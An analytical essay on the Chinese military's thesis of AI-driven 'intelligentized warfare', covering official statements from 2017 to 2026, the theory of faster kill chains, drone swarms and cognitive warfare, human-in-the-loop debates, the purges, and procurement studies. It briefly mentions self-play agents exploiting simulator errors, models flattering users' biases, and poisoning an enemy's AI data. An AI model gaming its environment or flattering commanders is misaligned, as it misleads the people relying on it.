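# Intelligentized warfare: the Chinese military's thesis of an AI-driven revolution in war

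## What the Chinese military means by intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the Chinese military's name for the kind of war it expects artificial intelligence (AI) to bring about. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party and answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping. PLA theorists divide military modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization (机械化) supplies modern weapons, informatization (信息化) connects them through networks and data, and intelligentization (智能化) applies AI to sensing, command, weapons and influence operations. Many of the theorists expect intelligentization to be a revolution in military affairs, a change in technology, organization and concepts large enough to make older ways of fighting obsolete. Some predict a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat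 moves too fast for human thought.

The Chinese suffix 化 works like "-ize", but official translators often drop it, so "intelligentized warfare" becomes "intelligent warfare". Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), writing for the American research organization CNA, use the shorter term for a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. The Chinese word is also used for both a programme and a forecast. "Military intelligentization" (军事智能化) is the programme of putting AI into the armed forces, while "intelligentized warfare" is a forecast of how wars will be fought. A government can pursue the programme without being sure of the forecast, and in its official texts China commits itself much more firmly to the programme.

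### The three stages in one air-defence battery

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, explains the stages as follows. Mechanization means modernizing weapons on a large scale until they match those of other major militaries in number and quality. Informatization means extracting digital data from those weapons and linking them together. Intelligentization means using AI to manage the resulting mass of information and to automate weapons, so that commanders can decide faster.

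Mechanization would give an air-defense battery at an airfield a modern radar, mobile launchers and missiles that can catch a fast jet. Its crew would still fight more or less alone, seeing only what their own radar detects and reporting by voice. If a hill hid an approaching cruise missile, they would find out late. Informatization would link the battery to distant radars, patrol aircraft and satellites. The missile behind the hill would then appear on the crew's screen because another unit's sensor had detected it, and they could prepare to fire before their own radar picked it up.

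People still do the sorting, however. When sixty drones and missiles arrive at once, some of them decoys, the screen fills faster than anyone can read it. In the intelligentized battery, software labels each track as a threat, a decoy or a friendly aircraft. It then matches targets to launchers across the whole district so that two crews do not fire at the same drone. It sends the plan to the commander for approval or, where the rules allow, carries it out.

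The stages come in this order because each depends on the one before. The software calculates from the tracks that the network delivers and is trained on years of recorded tracks. The network is of little use to a crew whose guns cannot reach the targets it reports. The earlier stages also create a need for AI. Wang and colleagues note that a large stock of modern weapons generates so much information that AI is needed to handle it, and that even before 2020 the PLA thought informatization would not reach its full potential without advances in "big data" and algorithms.

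Yet the PLA begins each stage before finishing the last. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the phases as successive but often overlapping. *Xi Jinping's Vision for Artificial Intelligence in the PLA* (Takagi, 2022) reports that PLA writers now speak of the "three-izations" (三化), which the force is to pursue in parallel. Takagi, a Japanese army officer, infers that parts of China's military are not yet even mechanized. He argues that this need not hold it back, since Germany defeated France in 1940 with an army that still depended mostly on horses and foot soldiers.

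The comparison is a good one, but it shows only that an army can fight in a new way while most of its troops remain unmechanized, provided that the units doing the new fighting have all the technology they need. The German divisions that broke through in 1940 had tanks with radios in them. For the PLA, this means that a battery or network needs the technology of the earlier stages to use that of the later ones, but the force as a whole can be in all three stages at once.

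A single unit can also be in more than one stage. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to lead on the intelligentization track"), a commentary in the military newspaper *PLA Daily*, Zhang (2026) complains that some units have received their new equipment but still plan by old habits, using intelligent platforms with the thinking of mechanized war.

### The official statements, 2017 to 2026

Xi's report to the 19th Party Congress in October 2017 included the phrase 加快军事智能化发展, "speed up the development of military intelligentization". Congress reports are the Party's most authoritative kind of document. The phrase appears in a passage on combat readiness, just before a call for better joint operations based on a "network information system".

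*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) states that the 2017 congress did not mention intelligentization, whereas Bresnick writes that Xi called for it there. The Chinese text in Xinhuanet's *党的十九大报告(双语全文)* (2017), a bilingual edition of the congress report, shows that Bresnick is right. The mistake may come from a separate sentence in the report, which sets goals for 2020 and covers only mechanization and informatization. The official English version also obscures the term by translating the key phrase as "speed up development of intelligent military". Takagi's earlier article correctly made the more limited point that intelligentization was missing from the 2020 goals.

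The forecast about war itself came in July 2019, in the government's defense white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). It states that war is evolving faster towards its informatized form, and that 智能化战争初现端倪. The official translation is "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", but the Chinese is closer to "the first signs of intelligentized warfare are appearing", which puts the beginning in the present. The previous white paper, from 2015, had also described weapons becoming more precise, smart, stealthy and unmanned, and war moving towards informatization, but it did not have the clause on intelligentized warfare.

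The next paragraph of the white paper, however, states that the PLA "has yet to complete the task of mechanization", urgently needs to improve its informatization, and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". Xi's 2020 deadline for basic mechanization was then one year away. The first official statement that intelligentized war was approaching therefore came with an admission that the first stage was unfinished. The white paper also warns of "technology surprise" and a widening generational gap in technology, which suggests that its drafters saw the new form of war as at least as much a danger to China as an opportunity.

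Wang and colleagues report that in 2020 Xi summarized the PLA's modernization as 机械化、信息化、智能化 (mechanization, informatization and intelligentization), on the way to a world-class military by the middle of the century. The 14th Five-Year Plan, which covered 2021 to 2025, included the instruction 加快机械化信息化智能化融合发展, or "accelerate integrated development" of the three. In 2017 Xi had given mechanization and informatization their own targets for 2020 and mentioned intelligentization elsewhere, but the plan used the word 融合 ("integrated" or "fused") to treat all three as one process.

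In his *Report to the 20th National Congress of the Communist Party of China*, Xi (2022) kept the combined term "informatized and intelligentized warfare" (信息化智能化战争) and presented both a forecast of future war and a programme for the PLA. He told the PLA to study the characteristics and laws of such warfare and to speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" (无人智能作战力量). The instruction to study these laws suggests that the leadership did not think its theorists had already worked them out. Pairing the two adjectives also leaves open whether intelligentized war is a separate form of war or a late phase of informatized war.

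The latest statement at this level dates from 30 July 2026, when the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on military modernization. According to Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), Xi called for wider military use of unmanned and intelligent technology, further work on the network information system, and for the PLA to 逐步构建智能化军事体系. Varma (2026), *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, quotes Xinhua's English wording, "gradually build an intelligent military system". A "system" (体系) is broader than the combat forces of 2022 because it includes command, logistics and training as well as drones. "Gradually" suggests a slower pace than the "speed up" of 2017 and 2022. One adverb is weak evidence, but it fits the rest of the speech, in which Xi made combat effectiveness the test of modernization, asked for realistic testing and evaluation, and demanded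 closer supervision of major projects as part of the fight against corruption.

None of these passages gives intelligentization a deadline of its own, and the forecast has changed little. In October 2026, *PLA Daily*'s *军规先于算法* (2026) ("Military rules before algorithms") stated that the form of intelligentized war is showing its first signs, 初现端倪, the same expression the white paper used seven years earlier. The article also warns that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone.

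### Who speaks for the PLA

Much of the alarming material in English comes from people who cannot commit the PLA to anything. The most authoritative sources are Party congress reports, Xi's speeches, five-year plans and white papers, because they bind officials and committees weigh their wording. White papers need slightly more caution because the government writes them partly for foreign readers.

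*Science of Military Strategy 2020*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, which trains senior officers, ranks below them. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) reads the book as a decisive turn in doctrine that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. The university teaches the concept to future generals, which is strong evidence that it has become orthodox. But "codify" is too strong a word, because a textbook is not an order for brigades to organize, train or fight in a particular way.

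The theory articles in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, rank next. Takagi (2025) reports that the paper typically prints four every Tuesday and Thursday, and that 132 of the roughly 370 published in 2023 referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. Publication there shows that an argument is acceptable and probably welcome, but does not make it policy. The contributors range from academics to officers in an air-defence brigade.

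Individual scholars writing in journals and books are the least authoritative sources, but they supply most of the detail and nearly all of the extravagant claims. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, found one author suggesting that *Star Wars* will "become a reality", and warned that such writings are not authoritative.

The more authoritative texts in this ranking are less specific. Xi's phrases are a few characters long, while the scholars describe swarms, machine commanders and battles on the seabed. Anyone who wants to know what the PLA concretely intends therefore has to rely on the scholars, who have the least authority to speak for it.

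Bresnick wrote in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare or on how exactly AI fits into them, and that the definitions remained "purposefully vague". Bassler and Noon had found much the same in 2021. Judging by public documents, this still appears to be true at the end of 2026. The July 2026 speech named a system to build but did not define it. Wang and colleagues had to piece together the PLA's views on AI from more than 100 articles in PLA-linked journals and newspapers, along with officers' public statements. A 2025 chapter from NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, does list intelligentized warfare among the military doctrines that the PLA reaffirmed after studying the war in Ukraine, but the PLA could have reaffirmed the doctrine without publishing its details.

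The PLA has not explained the concept in public, but it may have explained it to its own officers. It does not publish its operational regulations, and a classified one could contain a precise definition.

### What the PLA took from American programmes

The PLA has long modernized by watching the United States. According to Takagi's 2022 article, American precision weapons in the Gulf War of 1991 shocked the PLA into a "high-tech" programme, and the later wars in Iraq and Afghanistan encouraged informatization. At first there was no war fought with AI to study, so Chinese analysts studied American plans and projects, as the American analyst Elsa Kania documented in 2017. Two of these mattered most.

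The first was the Third Offset Strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched in November 2014 and his deputy, Robert Work, led. An "offset" uses technology to cancel an opponent's advantage. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army. Starting in the 1970s, it relied on precision weapons, stealth and better sensors. By 2014 China and Russia had precision missiles of their own, and Work looked for the next advantage in autonomy and in teams of humans and machines.

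Chinese writers took this as a warning. If the Pentagon was betting on AI, the gap that the PLA had spent two decades closing might open again, a fear expressed in the 2019 white paper's language about a technological generation gap. Chinese writers also adopted much of the content of Work's strategy, which had human-machine collaboration as one of its main components. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, finds PLA writers assuming that "human-machine collaborative decision making" will become the norm, with AI and officers complementing each other in command.

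Project Maven was smaller and more practical. Work set it up in April 2017, formally called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The team trained software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the footage, and the software was in use against the Islamic State group by the end of the year. "Algorithmic warfare" (算法战) became a common term in Chinese military writing. Maven also showed that a military might start with a narrow task for which it has a lot of data and too few people to review it. The *PLA Daily* articles that Takagi surveyed make the same case for AI in situational awareness, that sensors produce more data than staffs can process and AI can relieve the overload.

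It is harder to say how much of the Chinese concept is borrowed, since similar problems can lead two militaries to similar answers. Bresnick also points out that Chinese authors can face professional consequences for openly criticizing the PLA, and writing about American programmes is a safe way to say what the PLA lacks. The quantity of Chinese writing on these programmes may therefore exaggerate their influence somewhat. Takagi's comparison of the two literatures is more useful. In 2022 he identified four main uses that PLA authors foresee for AI. Three of them (unmanned weapons, information processing and faster decisions) are also common in American writing. He considers the fourth, using AI to influence an opponent's perceptions and will, distinctively Chinese.

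PLA writers also concluded that a new technology resets part of the competition, and that the side that is behind has less to lose from the reset. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve", as a driver might pass a faster car in a bend. Zhang used the same image in November 2026 to warn that whoever is half a beat slow will hardly get another chance to overtake.

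## The case that AI will transform war, and the place it leaves for commanders

PLA theorists argue that AI will revolutionize war mainly by speeding up decisions. They borrow a model from John Boyd, an American air force colonel who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, or the "OODA loop". The side that completes the loop faster acts while its opponent is still responding to a situation that has changed. Sheng, Liang and Song (2026) argue in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Understanding how combat systems become intelligentized"), a theory article in *PLA Daily*, that manual data processing has become the bottleneck. They expect the whole force to decide faster once AI is in the loop.

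### From faster decisions to a paralysed enemy

Faster decisions can let an attacker hit targets that would otherwise move away in time. Suppose an enemy radar truck stays in one place for thirty minutes. After spotting it, the attacker needs twenty-five minutes to identify it and approve the strike, and the missile needs another fifteen to launch and fly, so it always arrives too late. If software cuts the twenty-five minutes to five, the sequence takes twenty, and the attacker can hit any truck that a sensor spots in its first ten minutes on site. Soldiers call this sequence, together with the check on whether the strike worked, a kill chain. The software cannot shorten the fifteen minutes of launch and flight, and a force that already identifies targets and approves strikes quickly has little time left to save.

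The theorists would use this speed to paralyse the enemy's networks, sensors and command instead of destroying its forces piece by piece. In testimony to a US congressional commission, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) reports that Chinese scholars see modern war as "systems confrontation", which a side wins through this kind of attack, called "systems destruction warfare". A destroyer that receives no radar picture, orders or fuel, for example, contributes little even if it is undamaged. Under the PLA concept of multi-domain precision warfare (多域精确战), as the US Defense Department describes it, the PLA would use networks, big data and AI to find the weak points in an opponent's system, then strike them with forces from several domains together.

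Important nodes are defended, so the theory also relies on large numbers of weapons. Some of the *PLA Daily* articles that Takagi surveyed propose groups of cheap unmanned weapons, individually weak and with different functions, that coordinate like a flock of birds or a colony of bees and show an intelligence none has alone. Bassler and Noon found strategists describing piloted "mothership" fighters that direct drones, as well as swarms that overwhelm the enemy by numbers. In Iida's summary of the PLA debate, people withdraw from the front line to decide strategy and direct campaigns from the rear.

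No headquarters can steer thousands of such machines one by one. Sheng, Liang and Song therefore want commanders to do most of their work in advance, by setting the rules of engagement, the limits of each node's authority and how nodes cooperate. Large numbers of "micro decision centres" (微决策中心) would then sense, judge and act within those rules. The three also expect the force to keep learning during the war, with new data improving its algorithms, so that the side that learns faster pulls further ahead the longer the fighting lasts. If a lead in AI compounds this way, it amounts to a revolution and not just a faster kill chain, because an opponent with more ships or better missiles may never get the chance to use them.

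Two of these steps conflict. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the change in cognition in intelligentized war"), Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) describe a force in which single soldiers, drones and command centres all assess the situation and share the results, so the force keeps working after the enemy knocks out a command post. But an opponent can build such a force too, which would leave fewer nodes worth destroying, so the theory works best against an enemy who stays centralized. Learning during the war is also vulnerable to the enemy, who supplies much of the data. Sheng, Liang and Song themselves warn that "poisoned" data can corrupt a model, and that automated decisions can spread one node's failure until the whole system collapses.

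### The enemy's mind as a battlefield

Cognitive domain operations (认知域作战) target the perceptions, beliefs and decisions of enemy leaders, troops and publics. The most ambitious version comes from Pang Hongliang, a Chinese strategist who proposed the concept of intelligentized warfare as early as 2004. Takagi, in *New Tech, New Concepts*, describes the core of this thinking as direct control of the enemy's will. Militaries would compete for "intelligence dominance" (制智权) and "control of the brain" (制脑权, also translated as "mind superiority") as well as for control of the air and sea. In one of Pang's examples, a tiny machine disguised as a small animal enters the room of a president or commander and threatens the occupant at a chosen moment, while false news prepares the public to accept the resulting change of policy. Takagi sees why this would appeal to Beijing, since a landing on Taiwan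 would be difficult and could bring in the United States, and pressure on a few decision-makers might make it unnecessary.

Takagi warns that Pang's scenarios are not an official plan, but overstates the case by writing that Xi has officially adopted Pang's theory. The 2019 white paper adopted the term "intelligentized warfare" without defining it, which does not amount to endorsing Pang's account of it.

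The more ordinary articles in Takagi's survey propose studying a population's browsing and shopping records, as advertisers do, and fitting each message to its audience. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study of 52 Chinese articles published between October 2017 and December 2020, found that some writers would also attack the data, algorithms and computers an enemy uses to perceive the battlefield. This proposal is the easiest to believe because it doesn't depend on a theory of mind control. A commander who relies on software to sort tracks will quickly misjudge the situation if someone corrupts the tracks.

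*Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Sizov, 2026), a report on a Ukrainian news site, describes an article in the journal *China Military Science* by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu writes that cognitive warfare will replace the physical domain as the basis of advanced combat capability. He also wants algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time.

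### Overtaking instead of catching up

In 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then director of the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, predicted that AI would change how units organize, equip themselves and fight. He warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" and hoped to overtake "on the curve". That hope is central to Kania's reading of the PLA in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington. Kania argues that since the 1990s the PLA had focused on "trump card" weapons aimed at weak points in American networks, as an inferior force would. In AI it saw a field in which the United States had no decisive lead and perhaps could not get one, so it hoped for "leapfrog development" (跨越发展), a jump straight to the next way of fighting.

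By 2021 Kania was describing a PLA that wanted to overtake the US military as well as equal it, and that would probably depart from the American model because of its own strategic culture, organization and operational needs. Her earlier work on weapons suggests a smaller leap. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) found that the systems Chinese sources called autonomous or intelligentized had so far built on existing strengths in drones and missiles. Adding AI to good missiles can help a country a great deal, but it extends an advantage the country already has.

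Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College raised the prospect of a "battlefield singularity" in March 2016, days after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In this scenario, each side's machines force the other's to go faster, until no person can approve each step. Kania did not treat Chen's article as official, though she found similar views elsewhere. She reports that AlphaGo's victory led to high-level seminars in the PLA, and that one commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. In September 2017 an AI system called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat human teams seven to one at a Chinese war-gaming final.

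Kania qualified these findings. She noted a tendency towards "perhaps irrational enthusiasm", though some PLA authors wrote that AI was not all-powerful. She found no formal PLA strategy for AI and no agreed theory. She also relied on open sources, which were not enough to judge how good the systems were.

Some Chinese scholars reject the idea of a leap. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The effect of AI on the form of war and its strategic significance"), accept most of the mechanism, agreeing that AI improves individual units, makes unmanned ones cheaper, permits decentralized networks and speeds up Boyd's loop. But they conclude that the result is informatized war with intelligent units, a better version of the existing form. Both are civilian academics, at China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, so their view is weak evidence of PLA policy. But it is at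 least as plausible as the revolutionary one, because a good upgrade would also produce every effect the argument describes before the compounding lead. Iida reports a middle view from within the PLA debate, that the change could become revolutionary depending on how far AI develops.

### AlphaZero, horse manure and Douhet

Takagi's survey of theory articles from 2023 found 132 on intelligentization or military AI. Of these, 40 discussed decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 cognitive domain operations and 10 situational awareness. The greater attention to decision-making fits the shift from weapons towards a "battle brain" that Nouwens (2025) describes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*. Only about a tenth of the articles discussed cognitive domain operations, supposedly the most distinctively Chinese part of the concept.

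Takagi found authors who understand AI's weaknesses well. They write that most military data lack the labels machine learning needs, that enemies plant false information, and that language models answer at random outside their training data. They remain optimistic despite these problems, and Takagi examined their reasons.

One argument relies on AlphaZero, which used no human knowledge, learned by playing millions of games against itself, and beat its predecessor AlphaGo, which had learned from games between people. By analogy, an AI could learn to fight future wars without studying past ones. This appeals to the PLA, which has not fought a major war since 1979 and has little experience of its own for a machine to learn from. But AlphaZero could teach itself because Go has a few exact rules, both players see the whole board, and a computer can determine the winner without error. None of this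 is true of war. A system that trains against itself in a simulator learns to win in that simulator, even where this means exploiting the simulator's errors about a radar's range or when frightened troops will flee. Self-play cannot show that a tactic works in war, but it could find tactics that no officer has thought of and that would be worth testing in exercises.

The other argument is an analogy. According to the article Takagi cites, London had 300,000 horses early in the twentieth century and no solution to their manure, until the car made the problem irrelevant. The author suggests that many problems of conventional war may disappear in the same way. Some may, since a force without pilots would not need to rescue them. But the analogy gives no way to tell which problems will disappear, and the important ones here are deception and false data. Unlike the manure, these are created deliberately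 by an enemy, who will produce more of them as the PLA relies more on AI.

Takagi bases his own objection on the history of air power. In the 1920s, a school led by the Italian general Giulio Douhet held that bombers could win wars alone by terrorizing civilians into submission. Takagi writes that no country surrendered in the Second World War because of strategic bombing alone, and that defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. He concludes that theories fail when they expect a single technology to decide wars.

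The analogy holds for only part of the Chinese case. Douhet was wrong to think that aircraft could win wars alone, but they did transform war, and by 1945 a fleet without air cover was in grave danger. Most PLA theorists do not claim that AI will win alone. They want to build it into sensors, command, missiles and drones that would all be needed anyway, so Douhet's failure has little bearing on their argument. It applies much more directly to Pang, who shares Douhet's central bet that an attacker can break the enemy's will without first defeating its forces. Douhet also made too little allowance for how defenders would respond, which is a reason for caution about claims that a lead in AI will compound.

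Takagi himself gives the counter-example of Germany, which worked out its theory of armoured warfare in the 1920s, when the tank was still primitive. In 1940 it defeated a French army that had more and better tanks but used them to support infantry. Bold theories about new machines from the same decade thus had very different results, and an observer in 1925 would have had trouble telling which would succeed. We can use history to rule out the claim that AI alone will win, but not to settle whether the PLA's more moderate claim is right.

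### Whether the commander keeps the decision

If combat does become too fast for people, armies must decide what role people will keep. PLA writers describe the options in American terms. A human "in the loop" approves each action, a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. Kania suggested in 2017 that the PLA might be readier than the US military to take humans out of the loop. She had found little Chinese discussion of the legal and ethical problems, and some writers said openly that future war might require it. PLA commanders also tended to distrust their subordinates and to bypass them and direct units themselves, a habit known as "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥), and might prefer software to officers they thought incompetent. But she saw that the same reluctance to delegate could extend to software, and a Party army has reason to fear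 software that it cannot control. She doubted that the PLA had reached a consensus.

Later surveys mostly provide evidence against her suggestion. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most writers kept humans in command, especially at the strategic level, but allowed looser control over machines in tactical combat. Many appeared to draw on the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. Only a minority expected machines to replace humans completely.

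The largest body of evidence comes from *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026), which draws on about 57,000 *PLA Daily* articles on AI, command or Party control, selected from more than 145,000 published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number of articles stating that a human commander has the last word when the force uses AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share with such a statement went from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. The newspaper therefore kept reassuring readers of human authority as its enthusiasm for AI grew. However, articles linking AI to command, where the question naturally comes up, roughly tripled while the statements of human authority grew 3.4-fold, so the reassurance has hardly become more frequent relative to those articles.

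Lim found these articles by searching for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted if it placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human, in wording such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Lim claims only that this method measures how often the newspaper uses such language. He also notes that *PLA Daily* prints only authorized material, so it can show which position the institution has repeatedly authorized, but not what officers privately think. He calls this repetition evidence of commitment, not of sincerity.

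"Final authority" can also mean very little. Sheng, Liang and Song expect people to move from in the loop to on the loop and possibly out of it, and in the next sentence call the human the designer of the rules and the "final arbiter" (最终裁决者). Their article would probably count as affirming human authority by Lim's criterion. Yet in the force it describes, thousands of machines select and carry out actions that no person has seen, under rules that a person wrote beforehand. The article does propose safeguards, including human checkpoints in the decision chain and an automatic return to human judgement when the software is unsure. *PLA Daily*'s *善于向"柔性指挥"要战斗力* (2026) ("Getting combat power from 'flexible command'") likewise proposes varying delegated authority as the fighting requires, but under centralized and unified command.

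Kania's suggestion therefore holds only in a weaker form. The PLA does not express a wish to get rid of commanders, but some of its authors define command so that a commander can be absent from most decisions and still be officially in charge. It is harder to say whether this makes the PLA readier than the US military to leave such decisions to AI, because the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve every shot.

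It also matters why the newspaper wants humans to decide, because some reasons lapse as AI improves. According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?* (2025), the PLA told its forces that AI should guide human decisions and not replace them because it lacks self-awareness. Takagi found a similar argument, that people will remain supreme on the battlefield until a technological singularity arrives. Better AI would also partly weaken the case made in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), a Western article which holds that AI cannot reliably stand in for human strategic judgement and that its spread makes human involvement more important. It would not weaken the reason that Lim finds most prominent, that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. *PLA Daily* repeated that reason on 3 December 2026 in *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How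 command skills can meet the challenge of algorithms").

Practical doubts support the same conclusion. In November the newspaper argued in *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) ("A look at uncertainty in intelligentized command") that AI has hidden uncertainty in every step of command rather than removing it. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports another warning, about models that alter the facts to suit the user's biases. Both dangers call for a commander with enough experience to distrust AI output even when it appears certain.

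Lim argues that the PLA is running out of such commanders. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. They were the last top leaders with substantial operational experience. Only one of the six officers Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 was left: Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. In August Channel NewsAsia's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that new full generals held key commands but that acting or unconfirmed officers filled many other senior posts. The Party expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu on 21 September, and IANS's *Xi's purge of senior army officers poses fresh challenge to China's military* (2026) lists corruption, factionalism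 and breaches of political discipline among the accusations. Two days later The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported that key posts were still vacant.

Lim argues that the purges and the turn to AI have one cause. Xi does not fully trust his army's competence, so he removes commanders and hopes that machines will compensate. Xi's distrust is easier to accept than the claim that it explains both policies. The programme of intelligentization dates from 2017, well before these removals, and the official accusations concern loyalty and corruption. Pollpeter and Kerrigan looked for articles proposing AI as a remedy for the "five incapables", the PLA's own list of its officers' failings in command, and found none. This is weak evidence against Lim's view, because an official newspaper would be unlikely to print such a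 proposal. Kania thought in 2017 that the PLA might plausibly turn to AI for this reason, but no one has shown that this is Xi's motive.

Lim's contradiction does not depend on the motive. The PLA promises that experienced people will make the final decisions, yet it has removed the most experienced people it had. Intelligentization as Sheng, Liang and Song describe it would make the loss worse, because they expect the demands on human judgement to rise as the system becomes more intelligent. An officer who writes the rules for thousands of machines has to foresee, before the war begins, the situations in which those rules will go wrong, rather than learning from one strike before approving the next.

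## How far the Chinese military has put the idea into practice

Outside observers disagree about whether the PLA is turning its thesis into working forces. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) argue in *China's AI Arsenal*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, that the strategy is working. They examined thousands of procurement requests and concluded that the PLA "is delivering". Sceptics reply that the PLA's capabilities fall short of its rhetoric. Takagi doubts the theory itself, but the better evidence for the sceptics' case comes from Chinese military researchers, who complain of missing data and weak testing.

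The two readings share much of their evidence and even some of their authors. Bresnick collected the Chinese complaints in his 2024 report. In a longer study in February 2026, a month before the article appeared, the same three researchers wrote that they could not tell how successfully the PLA was adopting the technology. The article's first example of delivery is that the PLA "is developing" drone swarms, which doesn't show that it has them. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a given piece of evidence shows what the PLA wants, what it has bought or what its units use.

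### What the procurement records count

Requests for proposals are public calls for bids that show what the PLA wants, while award notices name the winner and show that a buyer agreed to pay. These documents don't show whether the product worked or reached a unit, and they omit classified purchases, which probably include the largest programmes.

As a historical baseline, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, found 343 public contracts for AI-related equipment from April to November 2020, or 1.9 percent of the 18,354 public equipment contracts they collected. Those contracts came from a larger set of 66,207 procurement records, which also includes inquiries, calls for bids, cancellations and classified notices. Only 21,086 of the records announce equipment contracts, including those that are not public.

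State-owned arms manufacturers, research institutes and regional commands placed most of the 18,354 contracts, while the PLA's five main service branches placed only 3,726. About one in twenty of the branches' contracts concerned AI, so the overall figure of 1.9 percent understates AI's share of the services' public contracts, at least by the study's broad definition. Fedasiuk and colleagues searched for 14 keywords such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", then removed 180 of the 523 results by hand. They acknowledge that they often could not tell what the "intelligence" of a vehicle consisted of.

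Their best-known figure, that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, is much less certain. They started from an official defence budget of $209 billion, of which about 41 percent, or $86 billion, goes on equipment, and took 1.9 percent of that as AI's share. They call the result a floor because it leaves out secret projects and research spending. But the 1.9 percent is AI's share of the number of contracts, not of the money spent. The AI contracts with a published price averaged $240,000 and came to about $49 million in total, whereas the $86 billion also pays for warships and fighters. If AI contracts are smaller than the average equipment purchase, the method overestimates spending, so the true figure could be above or below $1.6 billion.

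The PLA's visible purchases in 2020 were much more for drones than for a "battle brain". Vehicles, mostly drones, accounted for 121 of the 343 contracts, intelligence and surveillance for 63, and maintenance and logistics for 38. Command and control, the subject PLA theorists write about most, accounted for 15, and the few of these that the researchers could examine in detail were designed to support human decisions. Secrecy may explain part of the gap between theory and purchases, as the researchers suggest.

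### Private suppliers and state giants

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is the Chinese policy of sharing technology between the military and civilian companies and universities. The 2021 study seemed to show that the policy was succeeding, since 166 of the 273 suppliers were private companies, most of them with fewer than 50 employees. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, seemed to find the opposite. They collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, with 1,560 winners, and reported that state firms and research institutions with old ties to the military still lead, making up eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most contracts.

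The two studies counted differently:

| | Fedasiuk and colleagues | McFaul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April–November 2020 | January 2023–December 2024 |
| AI award notices | 343 | 2,857 |
| Suppliers classified | All 273 named | The 338 with at least two contracts |
| Subsidiaries | Counted separately | Credited to the parent where known |
| Share of these suppliers that are not state firms or research bodies | 61% | 72% |

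The later study found that non-state organizations made up a larger share of suppliers than the earlier study had found. But state firms in the later study won more contracts per organization and received more money. When subsidiaries' contracts are credited to their parent companies, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which makes radars and command systems, has 90 contracts, the most of any state firm. Excluding companies that won only one contract removes many small suppliers, and in 2020 most suppliers had won only one.

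Among the 338 suppliers, companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either state firms or research institutions. But the state firms' contracts were worth $242.9 million in total, against $100.8 million for the non-state companies, and were on average more than four times as large. About a fifth of the contracts in both groups had no published value. The PLA therefore has many civilian suppliers of small items, while the expensive work stays mostly with the old defence industry. McFaul and colleagues leave open whether military-civil fusion caused this or whether China's technology sector simply grew.

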